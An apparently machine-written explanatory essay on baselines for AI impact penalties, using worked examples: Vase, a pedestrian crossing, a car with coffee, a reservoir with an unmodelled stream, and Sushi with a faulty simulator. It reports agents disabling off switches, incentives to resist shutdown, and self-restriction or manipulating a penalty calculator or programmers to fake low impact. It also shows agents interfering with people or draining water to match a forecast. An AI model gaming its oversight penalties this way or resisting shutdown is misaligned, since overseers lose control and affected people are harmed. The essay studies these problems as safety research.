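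In Vika's other example, the default is more dangerous. An agent has to drive along a straight road to point B, and further along the road a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. Once the agent has accelerated, the car keeps its speed, so doing nothing carries it forward. The agent receives the penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates. At the light, driving on is the default and adds no penalty, while braking is a deviation that would probably add one. The inaction baseline instead compares the outcome with a world in which the car never set off and the pedestrian is unhurt, so the agent has a reason to stop.

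Stuart Armstrong, commenting on the post, took the example as a sign that impact measures need to know more about what things mean, so that they can distinguish effects that matter, such as a pedestrian's death, from those that don't, such as startling a pigeon. Vika replied that the deviation measure should make this distinction, because a death closes off more options. The fault in the example lies in the baseline, which gives the agent nothing to gain by stopping what it has set in motion, and it would be the same if a pigeon were on the road.

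Lindner and colleagues make a different criticism of rollouts but trace it to the same cause. In a rollout, the agent acts once and then does nothing. A robot that jumps can't prepare for its landing, so it is penalised for a fall it would have avoided. They suggest simulating the agent's future with some other policy, such as the one it is currently following. An agent that intended to close the door would then not be penalised for the vase when it opened the door. This would reduce the penalty for the careful plan, but only for an agent that sticks to it. Once outside, the agent could still walk away without closing the door and receive no further penalty, because the vase breaks in the stepwise baseline too.

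### Undoing the right things

Closing the door is desirable offsetting, because nobody asked for an open door or for what the wind does afterwards. Putting the rescued vase back on the belt is undesirable offsetting. The inaction baseline creates an incentive for both, which the stepwise baseline removes.

This is why Krakovna and colleagues recommend the inaction baseline together with a reward that the agent keeps earning while the task remains done. They concede that a reward can't list everything the agent should not do, which is why anyone wants an impact penalty. But the designer has to write down what the task is meant to achieve anyway.

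If such a reward isn't feasible, Vika suggests restarting the baseline each time the agent earns a task reward. The baseline then becomes the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing since that reward. In Vase, the agent earns its reward when it takes the vase off the belt. From then on the vase is also safe in the baseline, so putting it back would be a new deviation. On the way to the store, the agent earns nothing until it arrives, so the baseline is still the house with its door closed, and the agent has a reason to close the door. These incentives depend on when the agent earns its reward, not on the route it takes. A delayed effect that is still pending when the baseline restarts would become part of the new default, so this version still needs inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode.

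The restarted baseline works only if rewards are rare and mark real achievements. Designers often add small rewards for progress to help an agent learn, and each of these would restart the baseline. If the agent received a reward at every step, the restarted baseline would be the same as the stepwise baseline.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to rewarding states in which the task remains done. One is that such a state can have bad side effects of its own, and a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent accept them. In the two-state version of Vase, the absolute penalty came to about 0.5 per step, so with a weight of 1 the reward has to be above 0.5. If the designer sets it to 1, the reward exceeds the penalty by about 0.5 at every step, and the agent would accept further damage up to that amount if the damage were the only way to reach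 the rewarded state. The designer could set the reward just above the penalty, but would then need to know the penalty in advance.

They also point out that many tasks are never finished. An agent that controls a chemical plant, for example, collects reward continuously. This objection applies at least as strongly to the restarted baseline, which would restart constantly in such a plant.

The remaining objection is that an agent rewarded for every step in which the vase is safe loses future reward when somebody switches it off, so it has a new reason to prevent shutdown. This is more serious when the penalty counts only losses, because agents with such a penalty and the inaction baseline already disabled the off switch in the earlier experiments. A restarted baseline avoids this particular incentive, since the agent gets its reward only once.

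Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting is still unsolved and that the field needs a new baseline. They sketch one for tasks with a clear goal state. Given a causal graph of the environment, a designer could look up which variables the goal state directly affects, forbid the agent to interfere with those, and let it undo anything else. The vase's survival follows from taking it off the belt, so the agent would have to leave it alone. The open door doesn't follow from being at the store, so the agent could close it. They leave open how to extend this to other tasks. The sketch also depends heavily on the graph, because the agent may undo any consequence of the task that the graph omits.

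In a comment on Vika's post, adamShimi proposed comparing both possible next states with the present one. Hitting the pedestrian would then count as a bigger change than braking. Turner answered that this creates strong incentives to avoid shutdown, because being off is a very large change for an agent that is on and could stay on. The proposal would also bring back interference, since the diner's meal changes the present state whatever the agent does.

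### What the rollouts have to predict

The inaction baseline has a practical drawback that the stepwise baseline lacks. Its penalty depends on how long ago the agent started, because that determines what the no-action world would look like now. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the penalty depends only on the last state and action. Vika offers two ways around this. The designer can draw a single state at random from the no-action future and use it as the baseline throughout, or compute one penalty at the start by simulating the agent's whole policy and the inaction policy for a random number of steps and comparing the resulting states.

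As Vika explains in the comments, an inaction rollout needs only a partial model of the environment, one that predicts what the no-op does in each state. Simulating the agent's policy needs a complete model, which predicts the result of every action the policy might choose. The partial model can be much smaller. For the house, it has to describe what the wind does to an open room, but not what happens if the agent lifts the sofa.

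A no-op model is partial because it covers only one action, whereas the partial world models in safety proofs leave out variables. The no-op model still has to include everything that matters while the agent waits. If it leaves out the wind, its rollout will predict that the vase behind the open door stays intact. The model must also be accurate in states that the agent has brought about, such as an open door in a house where the door would otherwise always be closed.

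The stepwise baseline relies more on forecasts of delayed effects than the inaction baseline does. With rollouts, the stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the broken vase only if the model predicts the breakage when the agent opens the door, because after that, the breakage is part of the baseline. Under the inaction baseline, the broken vase differs from the no-action world from the moment it breaks, so the penalty doesn't require a forecast unless the damage occurs after the episode ends. However, the inaction baseline requires simulating the no-action world from the start of the episode.

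### Gaining by giving up options

Armstrong raised a further problem under Vika's post. An agent with an impact penalty may be willing to give up reward to have its future choices restricted. He calls such an agent time-inconsistent, because its preferences differ from those of its future self, and somebody who controlled the restriction could extract reward from it for nothing.

His example is a robot on a grid that earns a reward for the first time it stands on a blue button, eight steps away. The penalty is attainable utility with a single auxiliary reward, $p$, for the first time the robot stands on a red button. From a square $n$ steps away from the red button, the best the robot could do by that measure is $p\gamma^n$. If it moves from distance $n$ to distance $m$, it pays $p\,|\gamma^n - \gamma^m|$. The robot starts seven steps from the red button, passes within three steps of it on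 the way, and is seven steps from it again when it arrives. The charges for single steps add up to

$$2p\,(\gamma^3 - \gamma^7),$$

which is about $0.50p$ with $\gamma = 0.9$.

Now give the robot a free action that stops it from moving south for a number of turns. The red button lies to the south of its path. If the block lasts twelve turns, the fastest way to the red button is to walk to the square above it, wait for the block to end and then take three steps south, which takes fifteen turns in all. The robot pays once for this loss of ability:

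$$p\,(\gamma^7 - \gamma^{15}) \approx 0.27p.$$

After that, the robot can walk to the blue button without incurring a penalty. From every square on the way, it could still get back above the red button before the block ends, so taking a step instead of waiting doesn't change how soon it could press the red button. The robot does exactly what it would have done anyway but incurs about half the penalty. Longer inaction rollouts don't prevent this, because the robot can choose a longer block.

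The robot gives up the option of going south, which it never intended to use. Doing so lowers the penalty because the penalty measures what a robot that wanted to press the red button could do from the same place. Giving up options isn't always bad, and people may even prefer an agent that limits itself to what its task requires. But here the penalty falls by almost half while the robot's effect on the grid stays the same.

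The other two baselines have the same weakness. With either of them, the robot in the reference world stays where it started, seven steps from the red button. The real robot's penalty at distance $n$ is therefore $p\,|\gamma^n - \gamma^7|$, which is about $0.25p$ at the closest point. The penalty there falls to zero if the robot can ensure that it could never reach the red button in fewer than seven turns.

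Armstrong's follow-up post, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, argues that the agent's incentive to restrict itself comes from the deviation measure. Attainable utility and relative reachability both measure what the agent could achieve if it chose its actions as well as possible, so their values change when the set of available actions changes. A measure that compared only features of the world, such as the number of broken vases, would be an ordinary reward that depends on the present state and perhaps the previous one, so an agent would gain nothing by restricting itself. Changing the baseline doesn't remove the incentive, and giving up measures based on options would lose the advantages they had in the gridworlds.

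Rohin Shah replied that an agent with an ordinary reward function is normally time-consistent, and that the example is an exception only because the restriction is outside the formal environment. Including it in the environment requires an extra state variable that records whether the robot can currently go south. Formally, the robot then moves to a state in which one of its actions has no effect, rather than restricting its future self. But the penalty now depends on that variable, which Shah says is intuitively not what anyone wants. Armstrong makes the same point in the follow-up. The two descriptions are almost equivalent, and the robot behaves the same way under both.

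A reader of the follow-up doubted that free restrictions of this kind exist. A robot that breaks its own legs has taken an action missing from the model's list, which is a separate modelling error. The reader also noted that the trick depends on who computes the penalty. If something outside the robot computes it and still assumes that the robot can move south, the block doesn't help the robot. The robot would have to convince the outside calculator that its options had changed, and if it could do that, it might also be able to convince the calculator that it would never do anything with a high penalty.

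If a partial world model leaves out the state of the robot's legs, the robot can't break them to lower a penalty computed from the model. Oddly, a designer who adds the legs to make the model more complete reopens this loophole.

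## What should "no action" mean in the model?

In a gridworld, the no-op is easy to define: the agent stays on its square for one step. On a real machine, the designer has to decide what the no-op stands for. Krakovna and colleagues point out that inaction can mean that nobody ever deployed the system, or that the system follows some fixed policy, such as always taking the no-op. Two other options are a default that experts consider safe and having a person or older program do the job instead. The same action can look harmless against one baseline and destructive against another, and each baseline needs a different model.

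### Four versions of doing nothing

Armstrong and Levinstein use as their baseline the world in which the AI never turned on because something blocked its start signal. To simulate that world, a model has to leave out the AI and predict what its absence changes. They exclude variables such as the AI's own electricity consumption, which differs from the baseline however carefully the AI behaves. They would keep the whole county's consumption if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

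If the system instead takes the no-op at every step, the machine is present but idle, and the model has to predict only what happens as a result. For a system that produces text, Naiff and Goel suggest an empty string as the no-op. Lindner and colleagues note that this differs slightly from never deploying the system, because an agent's mere presence can change its surroundings. For example, an idle delivery robot may block a corridor, but a penalty measured against the no-op baseline would not count this effect because the robot blocks the corridor in the baseline too.

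A world where the agent is present but idle can differ greatly from one where it was never deployed. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* has a separate transition rule for the world without the agent. In its example, a 48 by 48 grid, a person in that world keeps moving the state towards the square they like best, and the world is worth about 7.8 to them. If the agent is present but chooses "stay" at every step, the state doesn't move and is worth only about 4.1. The paper uses these values to judge performance, but an impact penalty with "stay" as its no-op would have the same gap, because its baseline would be a world in which the person had stopped moving the state.

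A safe default is an action or policy chosen in advance, such as keeping a car in its lane. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the reference action can be fixed beforehand or come from a baseline policy. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, which proposes insuring AI agents action by action, pairs each action with a default that commits the agent to less. The default for sending an email is to save a draft, and the default for deleting a database table is to log the proposed deletion. A model can easily predict the effects of saving a draft, but to predict the effects of lane-keeping it must represent the bends in the road, the car's steering and the nearby traffic.

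The insurance charge is the risk of the action minus the risk of the default, so an operator who could choose the default afterwards would choose a risky one to lower the charge. The contract therefore fixes the default beforehand. The charge also depends on what the calculation assumes the agent will do next, and the paper doesn't claim there is a single correct charge.

The remaining candidate is whatever would do the job otherwise, such as an earlier controller or a person. The simulation can run an earlier controller's code, as long as it also supplies the sensor readings the code needs. A person is much harder to simulate. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* mentions a proposal by Vanessa Kosoy for agents that can hand any decision to a human. The baseline is the expected performance of an agent that always does so, and computing it requires predicting what the human would decide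 in every situation that comes up.

### The car on the winding road

Krakovna and colleagues use a driving example to show how the stepwise baseline can go wrong. If an agent driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car soon crashes. The agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash in the baseline would have spilled it anyway.

With inaction rollouts a little of the penalty remains. Count only the coffee, which has a value of 1 while it is in the cup, and suppose that the unsteered car crashes after $k$ steps. By the rollout formula, the baseline is worth $1-\gamma^k$ and the state after the spill is worth 0, so the penalty is

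$$1-\gamma^k.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a crash after three steps, the penalty is about 0.03. If the car in the baseline kept to its lane, the coffee would stay in the cup and the penalty would be 1. An absolute measure also penalizes the agent slightly at every bend, because steering postpones the crash.

The inaction baseline gives a different result if the agent began the journey itself. In that baseline, the car never left the garage and its seats are dry, so the penalty counts the spill in full. But it also counts the other effects of the journey, including the car's position, so once the passenger has got out, the agent has a reason to drive straight back.

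Lindner and colleagues describe a case in which the inaction baseline doesn't help. If the agent takes over from a human driver at speed, the car is already moving in the starting state, and doing nothing also ends in a crash. If nobody had switched the agent on, the human would still be driving.

| Meaning of "no action" | The car in the baseline | Penalty for the spill | What the model must predict |
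|---|---|---|---|
| Never switched on | in the garage, or on the road with a human driving | full | what the owner does without the system |
| No-op since the start | in the garage, or wrecked if the agent took over at speed | full, or almost none | the car with nobody steering since the start |
| No-op instead of the last action | about to crash | almost none | the car with nobody steering from now on |
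| Keeping to the lane | on the road | full | the road, the steering and nearby traffic |
| Earlier controller or human driver | on the road | full, unless the stand-in spills the coffee too | the stand-in's decisions |

Naiff and Goel extend the point to any task that is dangerous to interrupt halfway. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" as a better default for the car, but say that such defaults are hard to define without referring to the task. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a safe policy for each task. They add that this takes time and isn't always feasible, and that no one can use impact penalties for tasks needing continuous control until there is a solution.

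### What happens by default, or what ought to happen?

Lindner and colleagues say that the baseline should represent a safe policy that harms neither the environment nor the system itself, but Krakovna disagrees. In a comment on her post about baselines, adamShimi observed that the baseline is sometimes what should happen and sometimes what clearly should not, as when the car runs the red light. Shimi asked whether an impact measure should depend on whether the baseline is good, penalizing the agent for departing from a good baseline but not from a bad one.

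Vika replied that the baseline describes what happens by default. Its purpose is to filter out effects that the agent didn't cause. If nobody deploys the agent and someone dies in the meantime, the death isn't part of the agent's impact. Specifying what should happen instead usually requires human input for each environment, which impact measures are generally meant to avoid.

Turner also asked how anyone would know what should happen, but then suggested training a "dumber" policy and using it in place of the no-op in the stepwise baseline. This would help encode what should normally happen, and the agent would then improve on the dumber policy. For the car, the dumber policy might be a basic program that follows the road.

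Vika's answer works well for the world in which nobody deployed the system, because what happens there doesn't depend on how a designer defines the no-op. It works less well for the stepwise baseline, where somebody has to define the no-op. For a moving car, the no-op could mean releasing the steering wheel, holding the last steering angle or braking gently to a halt. Nothing about the car makes one of these the natural default, so a designer who chooses the gentle stop is already judging what should happen.

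A default chosen for its safety has the opposite weakness, because the penalty ignores any harm that the default also does. If the default is an older driving program that clips the kerb on tight bends or doesn't brake for pedestrians, the penalty won't discourage the new agent from doing the same. The default also has to be safe in every state the new agent might reach, including states the older program never encountered.

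If a machine can't safely stop acting, I expect that someone will have to choose a default for it. It then seems sensible to follow the insurance proposal's rule and fix the default before anyone knows which choice would lower the penalty.

### What people do when the system stays silent

Even a default that only describes what would happen is hard to simulate, because people respond when a machine they rely on does nothing. They restart it, call someone or do the work by hand. A formal model of the machine and its surroundings usually leaves out these responses.

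Armstrong and Levinstein mention two such responses in a footnote. If the AI failed to start, people who had thought this almost impossible would doubt their probability estimates, and they would probably try again. Trying again undermines the baseline because, if the owners press the button a minute later, the baseline world also contains the AI. Even a drastic plan then differs from the baseline mainly by a minute's delay.

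A forum post that they cite, *humans get different counterfactuals*, proposes sending the start signal through two stages. The first stage blocks it with a probability of 1%, and the second with a tiny probability $\epsilon$. People can't tell which stage blocked the signal, so after a failed start they should believe that it was the first with probability

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99\,\epsilon} \approx 1 - 100\,\epsilon.$$

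People then treat the failure as the ordinary one-in-a-hundred case, which is likely enough to plan for. They might take out insurance or commit to not trying again immediately. The AI's baseline is still the world in which the second stage blocked the signal. This setup makes people's behaviour in the baseline more sensible, but somebody still has to predict it.

Armstrong and Levinstein also try to prevent people from noticing the AI's absence. They put the AI in a sealed box that hides whether it is on. If it is off, a human, a chatbot or a weaker AI in the box answers instead, so people outside get a message either way. The penalty would then reward the AI for imitating the stand-in, so they compare only worlds where the advice turned out well. If the box recommends one of a thousand stocks, they compare the AI's winning choice with a random choice that happened to win. This might work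 for a system that gives advice, but people can see when a car or a boiler isn't running.

Stand-ins also make impact easier to miss. *Low impact*, an Arbital article on AI alignment, describes two AIs with the same task, each of which would take over if the other stopped. Whether or not one AI acts, the outcome is almost the same, so each has almost no measured impact, however much the two change together. An AI could create this situation by building its own backup. A human stand-in has the same effect. If a gardener would have sprayed the same pesticide if the AI hadn't, the penalty doesn't count the damage. The article also warns that an AI could manipulate its programmers into behaving as they would have if it had done nothing.

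The fallback can also disappear over time. Naiff and Goel note that people make decisions based on changes an agent made long ago, so undoing those changes can cause severe harm. After ten years of automatic pumping, a town may no longer have a pump crew. The crew would still be there if the system had never been installed, but there would be no crew to take over if the system stopped today.

### How one resident reverses the verdict

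Suppose a system controls the heating of a house on a freezing night. Its model has two variables for the next morning: whether the cellar's water pipe is intact and whether the cellar is dry. The deviation is the number of variables that differ from the inaction baseline, and the safety clause allows a deviation of at most one.

The system can heat the whole house, which protects the pipe, or save fuel by heating only the bedrooms, in which case the pipe bursts and floods the cellar. If it does nothing, the house goes cold. The model then predicts that the pipe bursts, unless it includes a resident who wakes up cold and lights the boiler by hand, which saves the pipe.

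| Plan | Deviation, resident omitted | Deviation, resident included |
|---|---|---|
| Heat the whole house | 2 (forbidden) | 0 (allowed) |
| Heat only the bedrooms | 0 (allowed) | 2 (forbidden) |

If the model leaves out the resident, the clause allows the flood and forbids the plan that prevents it. Under the second plan, the bedroom is warm, so the resident has no reason to get up and doesn't save the pipe. A fallback that works when the system does nothing may fail when the system does only part of the job.

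If the resident would light the boiler with probability $q$, the expected deviation is $2(1-q)$ for heating the whole house and $2q$ for heating only the bedrooms. The verdict on both plans changes at $q = 0.5$, so it depends on a fact about the resident that a model of boilers and pipes doesn't contain. A truncated measure, which counts only losses, would allow heating the whole house whether or not the model includes the resident, but it would still allow the flood if the model leaves the resident out.

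### A set of possible people

Dalrymple and colleagues expect that world models will often have to include people. They doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate, and remark that such a model would itself be artificial general intelligence. They propose giving the model a set of possible behaviours for each person and having the verifier check the safety specification for every behaviour. The rest of the model can be more precise. For example, it could describe the sensors rigorously and social life more loosely.

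For a specification such as "the boiler never overheats", a larger set of behaviours makes the proof more conservative. With a low-impact clause, it also changes the baseline. Suppose the set contains one resident who lights the boiler when the house is cold and one who doesn't. Heating the whole house violates the clause with the second resident, and heating only the bedrooms violates it with the first, so the verifier rejects both plans. It accepts doing nothing because that always matches the baseline, even though the cellar floods with the second resident.

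Counting only losses gives a better result here. Heating the whole house then passes with both residents, while heating only the bedrooms still fails with the first. But this truncation also allowed agents to disable their off switch in the gridworlds.

Each behaviour in the set has to be a rule, such as "light the boiler if the bedroom falls below ten degrees", and the verifier has to use the same rule with and without the system's action. If the resident's rule could differ between the two runs, even doing nothing could have a deviation of 2.

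The rules can also change once people get used to a system. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles. A set based on how people drove before the vehicles arrived could omit this behaviour, so the verifier would never check it.

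## What goes wrong when the observed world is compared with a simulated no-action world?

Sensors can measure the variables in a system's model while the system is running, but the no-action baseline has to be simulated. If the simulation leaves out a stream or a hungry diner, the penalty counts their effects as if the system had caused them. A short calculation shows how large this error can be and how a system could benefit from it. The calculation and its reservoir example do not come from a published paper, but the bounds on error growth further down do.

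### Splitting the measured deviation

As before, $x_t$ is the measured value of the modelled variables, $x'_t$ is their value in the true no-action world, and $\hat{x}'_t$ is their value in the simulated one. Subtracting $x'_t$ and adding it back gives

$$x_t - \hat{x}'_t = \underbrace{(x_t - x'_t)}_{\text{true effect}} + \underbrace{(x'_t - \hat{x}'_t)}_{\text{baseline error}}.$$

The penalty depends on the size of the difference between the observed world and the simulated no-action world. This difference is the sum of the true effect and the baseline error, which can't be computed separately. If the two have the same sign, they add up and the system is penalized for spurious impact. If they have opposite signs, they offset each other and the penalty can leave out some real impact. The penalty is wrong by at most the size of the baseline error.

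With the inaction baseline, the system cannot change the baseline error, because both terms of that error describe a world without the system. It can change only its own effect. The penalty is therefore smallest when its effect exactly cancels the error, making the real world match the simulated one. A system that has no effect is still penalized for the whole error.

The same split applies to the other two baselines. The starting-state baseline amounts to a forecast that nothing will change, so its error is all the natural change since the start. For the stepwise baseline, $x'_t$ is the state that would have followed from yesterday's real state if the system had done nothing today. The simulation starts from yesterday's measured state, so it can accumulate error over only one step.

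### A reservoir with an unmodelled stream

Suppose a system controls the outlet of a reservoir that is at level 100 when the system is switched on. In the system's world model, the reservoir loses 1 unit a day to evaporation and seepage. The model omits a small stream that adds 0.4 units a day, so the actual loss without any releases is 0.6 units a day. After 10 days, the true no-action level is 94 and the simulated one is 90.

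Compare three policies, taking the difference in level as the deviation measure:

| Policy | Level on day 10 | True effect | Starting-state penalty on day 10 | Inaction penalty on day 10 | Stepwise penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 94 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0.4 every day |
| Release 3 units on day 3 | 91 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 2.6 on day 3, 0.4 on other days |
| Release 0.4 units every day | 90 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

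The system is penalized for doing nothing under every baseline. Under the inaction baseline, releasing 3 units counts as a deviation of only 1, because the stream has added 4 units that the model doesn't predict. Releasing 0.4 units a day has the largest effect by day 10, but its penalty is zero under both simulated baselines because it removes exactly the water that the stream adds.

A system that maximizes reward cares about the total over time. These are the sums over the first ten days, with the stream missing from the model and with the stream included:

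| Policy | Inaction, stream missing | Inaction, stream included | Stepwise, stream missing | Stepwise, stream included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 22 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Release 3 units on day 3 | 8 | 24 | 6.2 | 3 |
| Release 0.4 units every day | 0 | 22 | 0 | 4 |

When the model leaves out the stream, doing nothing and draining the reservoir a little every day swap scores. With the inaction baseline, even the single large release now scores much better than doing nothing. With the stepwise baseline, that release still scores worse than doing nothing, as it should, but the daily release scores better than both.

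The starting-state baseline, which needs no model, ranks all three policies correctly. This is partly luck, because the water was going to fall anyway and a release lowers it further. If the system could also pump water in, it could avoid any penalty by adding 0.6 units a day to hold the level at 100, which would again be interference.

A model improves on the starting state as a baseline only if its errors are smaller than the natural change it is meant to predict. Here the model is wrong by 0.4 units a day and the starting-state baseline by 0.6. If the stream brought in 1.2 units a day, the reservoir would rise by 0.2 and the model would still predict a fall of 1. The model's error would then be six times the error from assuming that nothing changes.

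### Paid to match the forecast

The daily release serves only to lower the penalty, so the penalty creates an interference incentive as defined earlier. With no task reward and a penalty weight of $\beta$, doing nothing for ten days scores $-4\beta$ under the stepwise baseline and $-22\beta$ under the inaction baseline. Releasing 0.4 units a day scores 0 under both.

Tong and colleagues say they chose the stepwise baseline in their grids partly because not acting then incurs no penalty. That is true when the simulator predicts the no-op correctly, but in the reservoir example, omitting a single inflow makes it false. Designers raise the penalty weight $\beta$ to make a system more cautious, but here a higher weight only strengthens the system's incentive to drain the water.

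Control engineers deliberately build machines that do this. A disturbance observer compares a machine's measured response with the response a simple model predicts, and attributes the difference to a disturbance. The controller then subtracts that disturbance from its next command. *Tackling Sim-to-Real Mismatch Through Sampling-Based Disturbance Observers* (2026) illustrates the method with a scalar integrator, a system that adds up its inputs, much as a reservoir does. If the model is otherwise exact, the prediction error equals the disturbance, and the controller can cancel it at the next step. In the reservoir, the prediction error is 0.4, and the controller cancels it by releasing 0.4.

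Forcing a robot arm to follow a model is useful because the engineer wants the arm to behave that way. But the model in an impact penalty is supposed to describe what the world does when left alone, so a system that forces the world to follow it is changing the world.

The two simulated baselines differ in how large a correction they reward at one time. Suppose the system has done nothing for 100 days, so the true level is 40 but the simulated no-action level is 0. Under the inaction baseline, the system can remove a penalty of 40 by releasing all the water at once. Under the stepwise baseline, the same release would raise that day's penalty from 0.4 to 39.6. The stepwise baseline never rewards a sudden correction larger than one day's error. But it rewards that small correction every day, and a system that makes it every day from the start also has an empty reservoir on day 100.

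### How fast the error grows

The reservoir's errors add up from day to day. In other systems, errors can shrink or multiply, depending on how sensitive the model's prediction is to its starting state. Let $L$ be this sensitivity, so that the model's next-step predictions from two starting states differ by at most $L$ times the difference between those states. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error the model can make in one step.

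Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a bound on the error after $t$ steps of a fixed sequence of actions, such as doing nothing $t$ times. For the inaction baseline it gives

$$\text{error after } t \text{ steps} \;\le\; \varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{t-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^t - 1}{L - 1},$$

or $\varepsilon t$ when $L = 1$. The reasoning takes one line. At each step the model adds a fresh error of at most $\varepsilon$, and it multiplies the error it already had by at most $L$. The stepwise baseline goes back to the measured state every time, so its error stays at or below $\varepsilon$.

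The theorem also applies when outcomes are random, in which case the error is the distance between two probability distributions. Asadi, Misra and Littman show that the bound is tight for deterministic linear models, meaning that no smaller bound holds for all of them. The reservoir's error reaches the bound exactly, with $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.4$ and an error of 4 on day 10.

With the same $\varepsilon$ of 0.4 and other values of $L$, the bounds are:

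| Sensitivity $L$ | Stepwise, any day | Inaction, day 10 | Inaction, day 30 | Inaction, day 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 4 | 12 | 40 |
| 1.1 | 0.4 | 6.4 | 66 | about 55,000 |

A sensitivity of 0.9 would suit a reservoir that leaks faster when it is fuller, so that some of any extra water drains away. *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (2026) derives the same closed form and notes that the error levels off when $L$ is below 1. Its version also includes an error in the starting state, which is multiplied by $L$ at every step. If $L$ is 1 and the reservoir's level is misread by 2 units on the first day, the inaction baseline would still be wrong by 2 units a year later.

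*Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) describes sensitivities above 1 as the norm in control tasks with chaotic motion or where a robot physically handles objects. In these tasks, a long no-action simulation soon becomes useless for judging small effects, even if each step is nearly right.

The total penalty for doing nothing grows faster still. In the reservoir it is $0.4\,t$ under the stepwise baseline and $0.4 \cdot t(t+1)/2$ under the inaction baseline. After ten days these are the 4 and 22 in the table, and after 100 days they are 40 and 2,020. Designers would probably have to choose a much smaller $\beta$ for the inaction baseline to keep the system from spending effort on a forecasting error. But a smaller $\beta$ gives weaker protection against real damage.

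The first of three qualifications to these bounds concerns what $\varepsilon$ has to cover. The theorem assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, which isn't true of $x$ when something outside the model also affects it. The argument still works with the model's own sensitivity, but $\varepsilon$ then has to cover any effect the omitted variables might have on $x$. In the proof in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026), $\varepsilon$ only has to hold for the states and actions that the simulation passes through. For the inaction baseline, those states belong to the no-action world, which nobody can observe once the system has begun to act.

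Inaction rollouts also weaken the stepwise guarantee, because a difference of $\varepsilon$ at the start can become $\varepsilon L^k$ after $k$ steps. With the discounted weights from the rollout formula, the bound for a penalty on the level itself is

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma L}, \qquad \text{as long as } \gamma L < 1.$$

For the reservoir this is still 0.4, because the model lowers both levels at the same rate. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $L = 1.005$ it is almost twice $\varepsilon$, and once $L$ exceeds about 1.01 there is no finite bound. A designer who adds rollouts to catch delayed effects may therefore bring back the growing errors that the stepwise baseline avoids.

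Finally, more data doesn't necessarily make $\varepsilon$ small. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies linear systems in which a modeller measures only some of the variables but treats them as the whole state. If the modeller fits a one-step model and applies it repeatedly, the forecasts stay biased however long the record is. In one example with two variables, disturbances are eventually multiplied by 0.9 at each step. A one-step model fitted to noisy measurements of the first variable multiplies them by 0.99 instead, so it predicts that they will last far longer than they do.

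Somalwar and colleagues also tested a direct forecast, which uses a separate formula for each number of steps ahead. The repeated one-step model made better use of the data when the modeller could measure everything, but the direct forecast had the smaller bias when some variables were hidden. For the reservoir, a direct forecast would predict the water level after ten days with the outlet closed, using past ten-day stretches when it stayed closed. Those records would include the stream's contribution even if nobody knew about the stream.

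*Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) explains why direct forecasts can help. A repeated forecast feeds each prediction back into an imperfect model, so from the second step on, the input is inaccurate too and may even be a state that can't occur in reality. Direct forecasts remove this second source of error, and so does the stepwise baseline, which only ever predicts one step from a measured state. But a model that forecasts directly has to learn a more complicated relationship as the horizon grows, so this approach relocates the difficulty of long-range prediction without eliminating it, according to *Beyond Myopic World Models*.

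### Sushi without the diner

In the reservoir, an omitted variable makes the system waste water, but omitting a person from the model can give the system a reason to work against that person. In the Sushi gridworld, the inaction baseline kept the agent from taking the diner's food because the simulator was perfect, so the diner also ate in the simulated no-action world.

It is easy to remove the diner from the simulator without changing anything else, because Krakovna and colleagues used their perfect model only to predict the outcomes of the no-op. Their agent estimated reachability from transitions it had encountered, so it would still learn that nobody can bring back an eaten dish. Only the no-action world would change, with the dish travelling to the end of the belt and staying there forever.

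Go back to the two-state world, where the dish is either intact or eaten for good. With undiscounted relative reachability and the inaction baseline, the penalty for each step after the diner's mealtime is:

| Simulator | Agent leaves the dish alone | Agent takes the dish off the belt |
|---|---|---|
| With the diner | 0 | 0 (truncated) or 0.5 (absolute) |
| Without the diner | 0.5 | 0 |

The agent gains nothing by taking the dish when the simulator includes the diner. But if the simulator omits the diner, the agent is penalized 0.5 at every step for a meal it didn't cause, and it can avoid the penalty by preventing the meal. The starting-state baseline created the same incentive in the original experiment. The two baselines are now the same for the dish, because a simulation that omits the only cause of a change predicts that the change won't occur.

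The stepwise baseline gives the agent the same incentive in a weaker form. When the diner eats, the dish disappears from the observed world but remains in the simulated one, and the agent receives a penalty of 0.5. One step later, the empty belt is part of the baseline, so the penalty doesn't recur. If ten steps remain in the episode, starting with the meal, taking the dish avoids a total penalty of 0.5 under the stepwise baseline and 5 under the inaction baseline. In the full gridworld, moving the dish could also have a downside for the agent, so the smaller reduction might not justify a detour for some penalty weights and task rewards. The original Sushi layout requires no detour, so even the smaller reduction would be enough.

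Nobody seems to have run Sushi with a faulty simulator, so the size of the effect in a trained agent is unknown. But the direction follows from the definitions and doesn't depend on a subtle flaw in the model. The simulator correctly predicts every square, every movement of the belt and every step of the agent, but gets one event wrong. This error would barely change an average accuracy score, just as the missing tiebreak rule in Aguilar Martín's board game was hard to detect from average accuracy. It does increase the bound in the previous section, because $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in any single step, which here is a whole dish.

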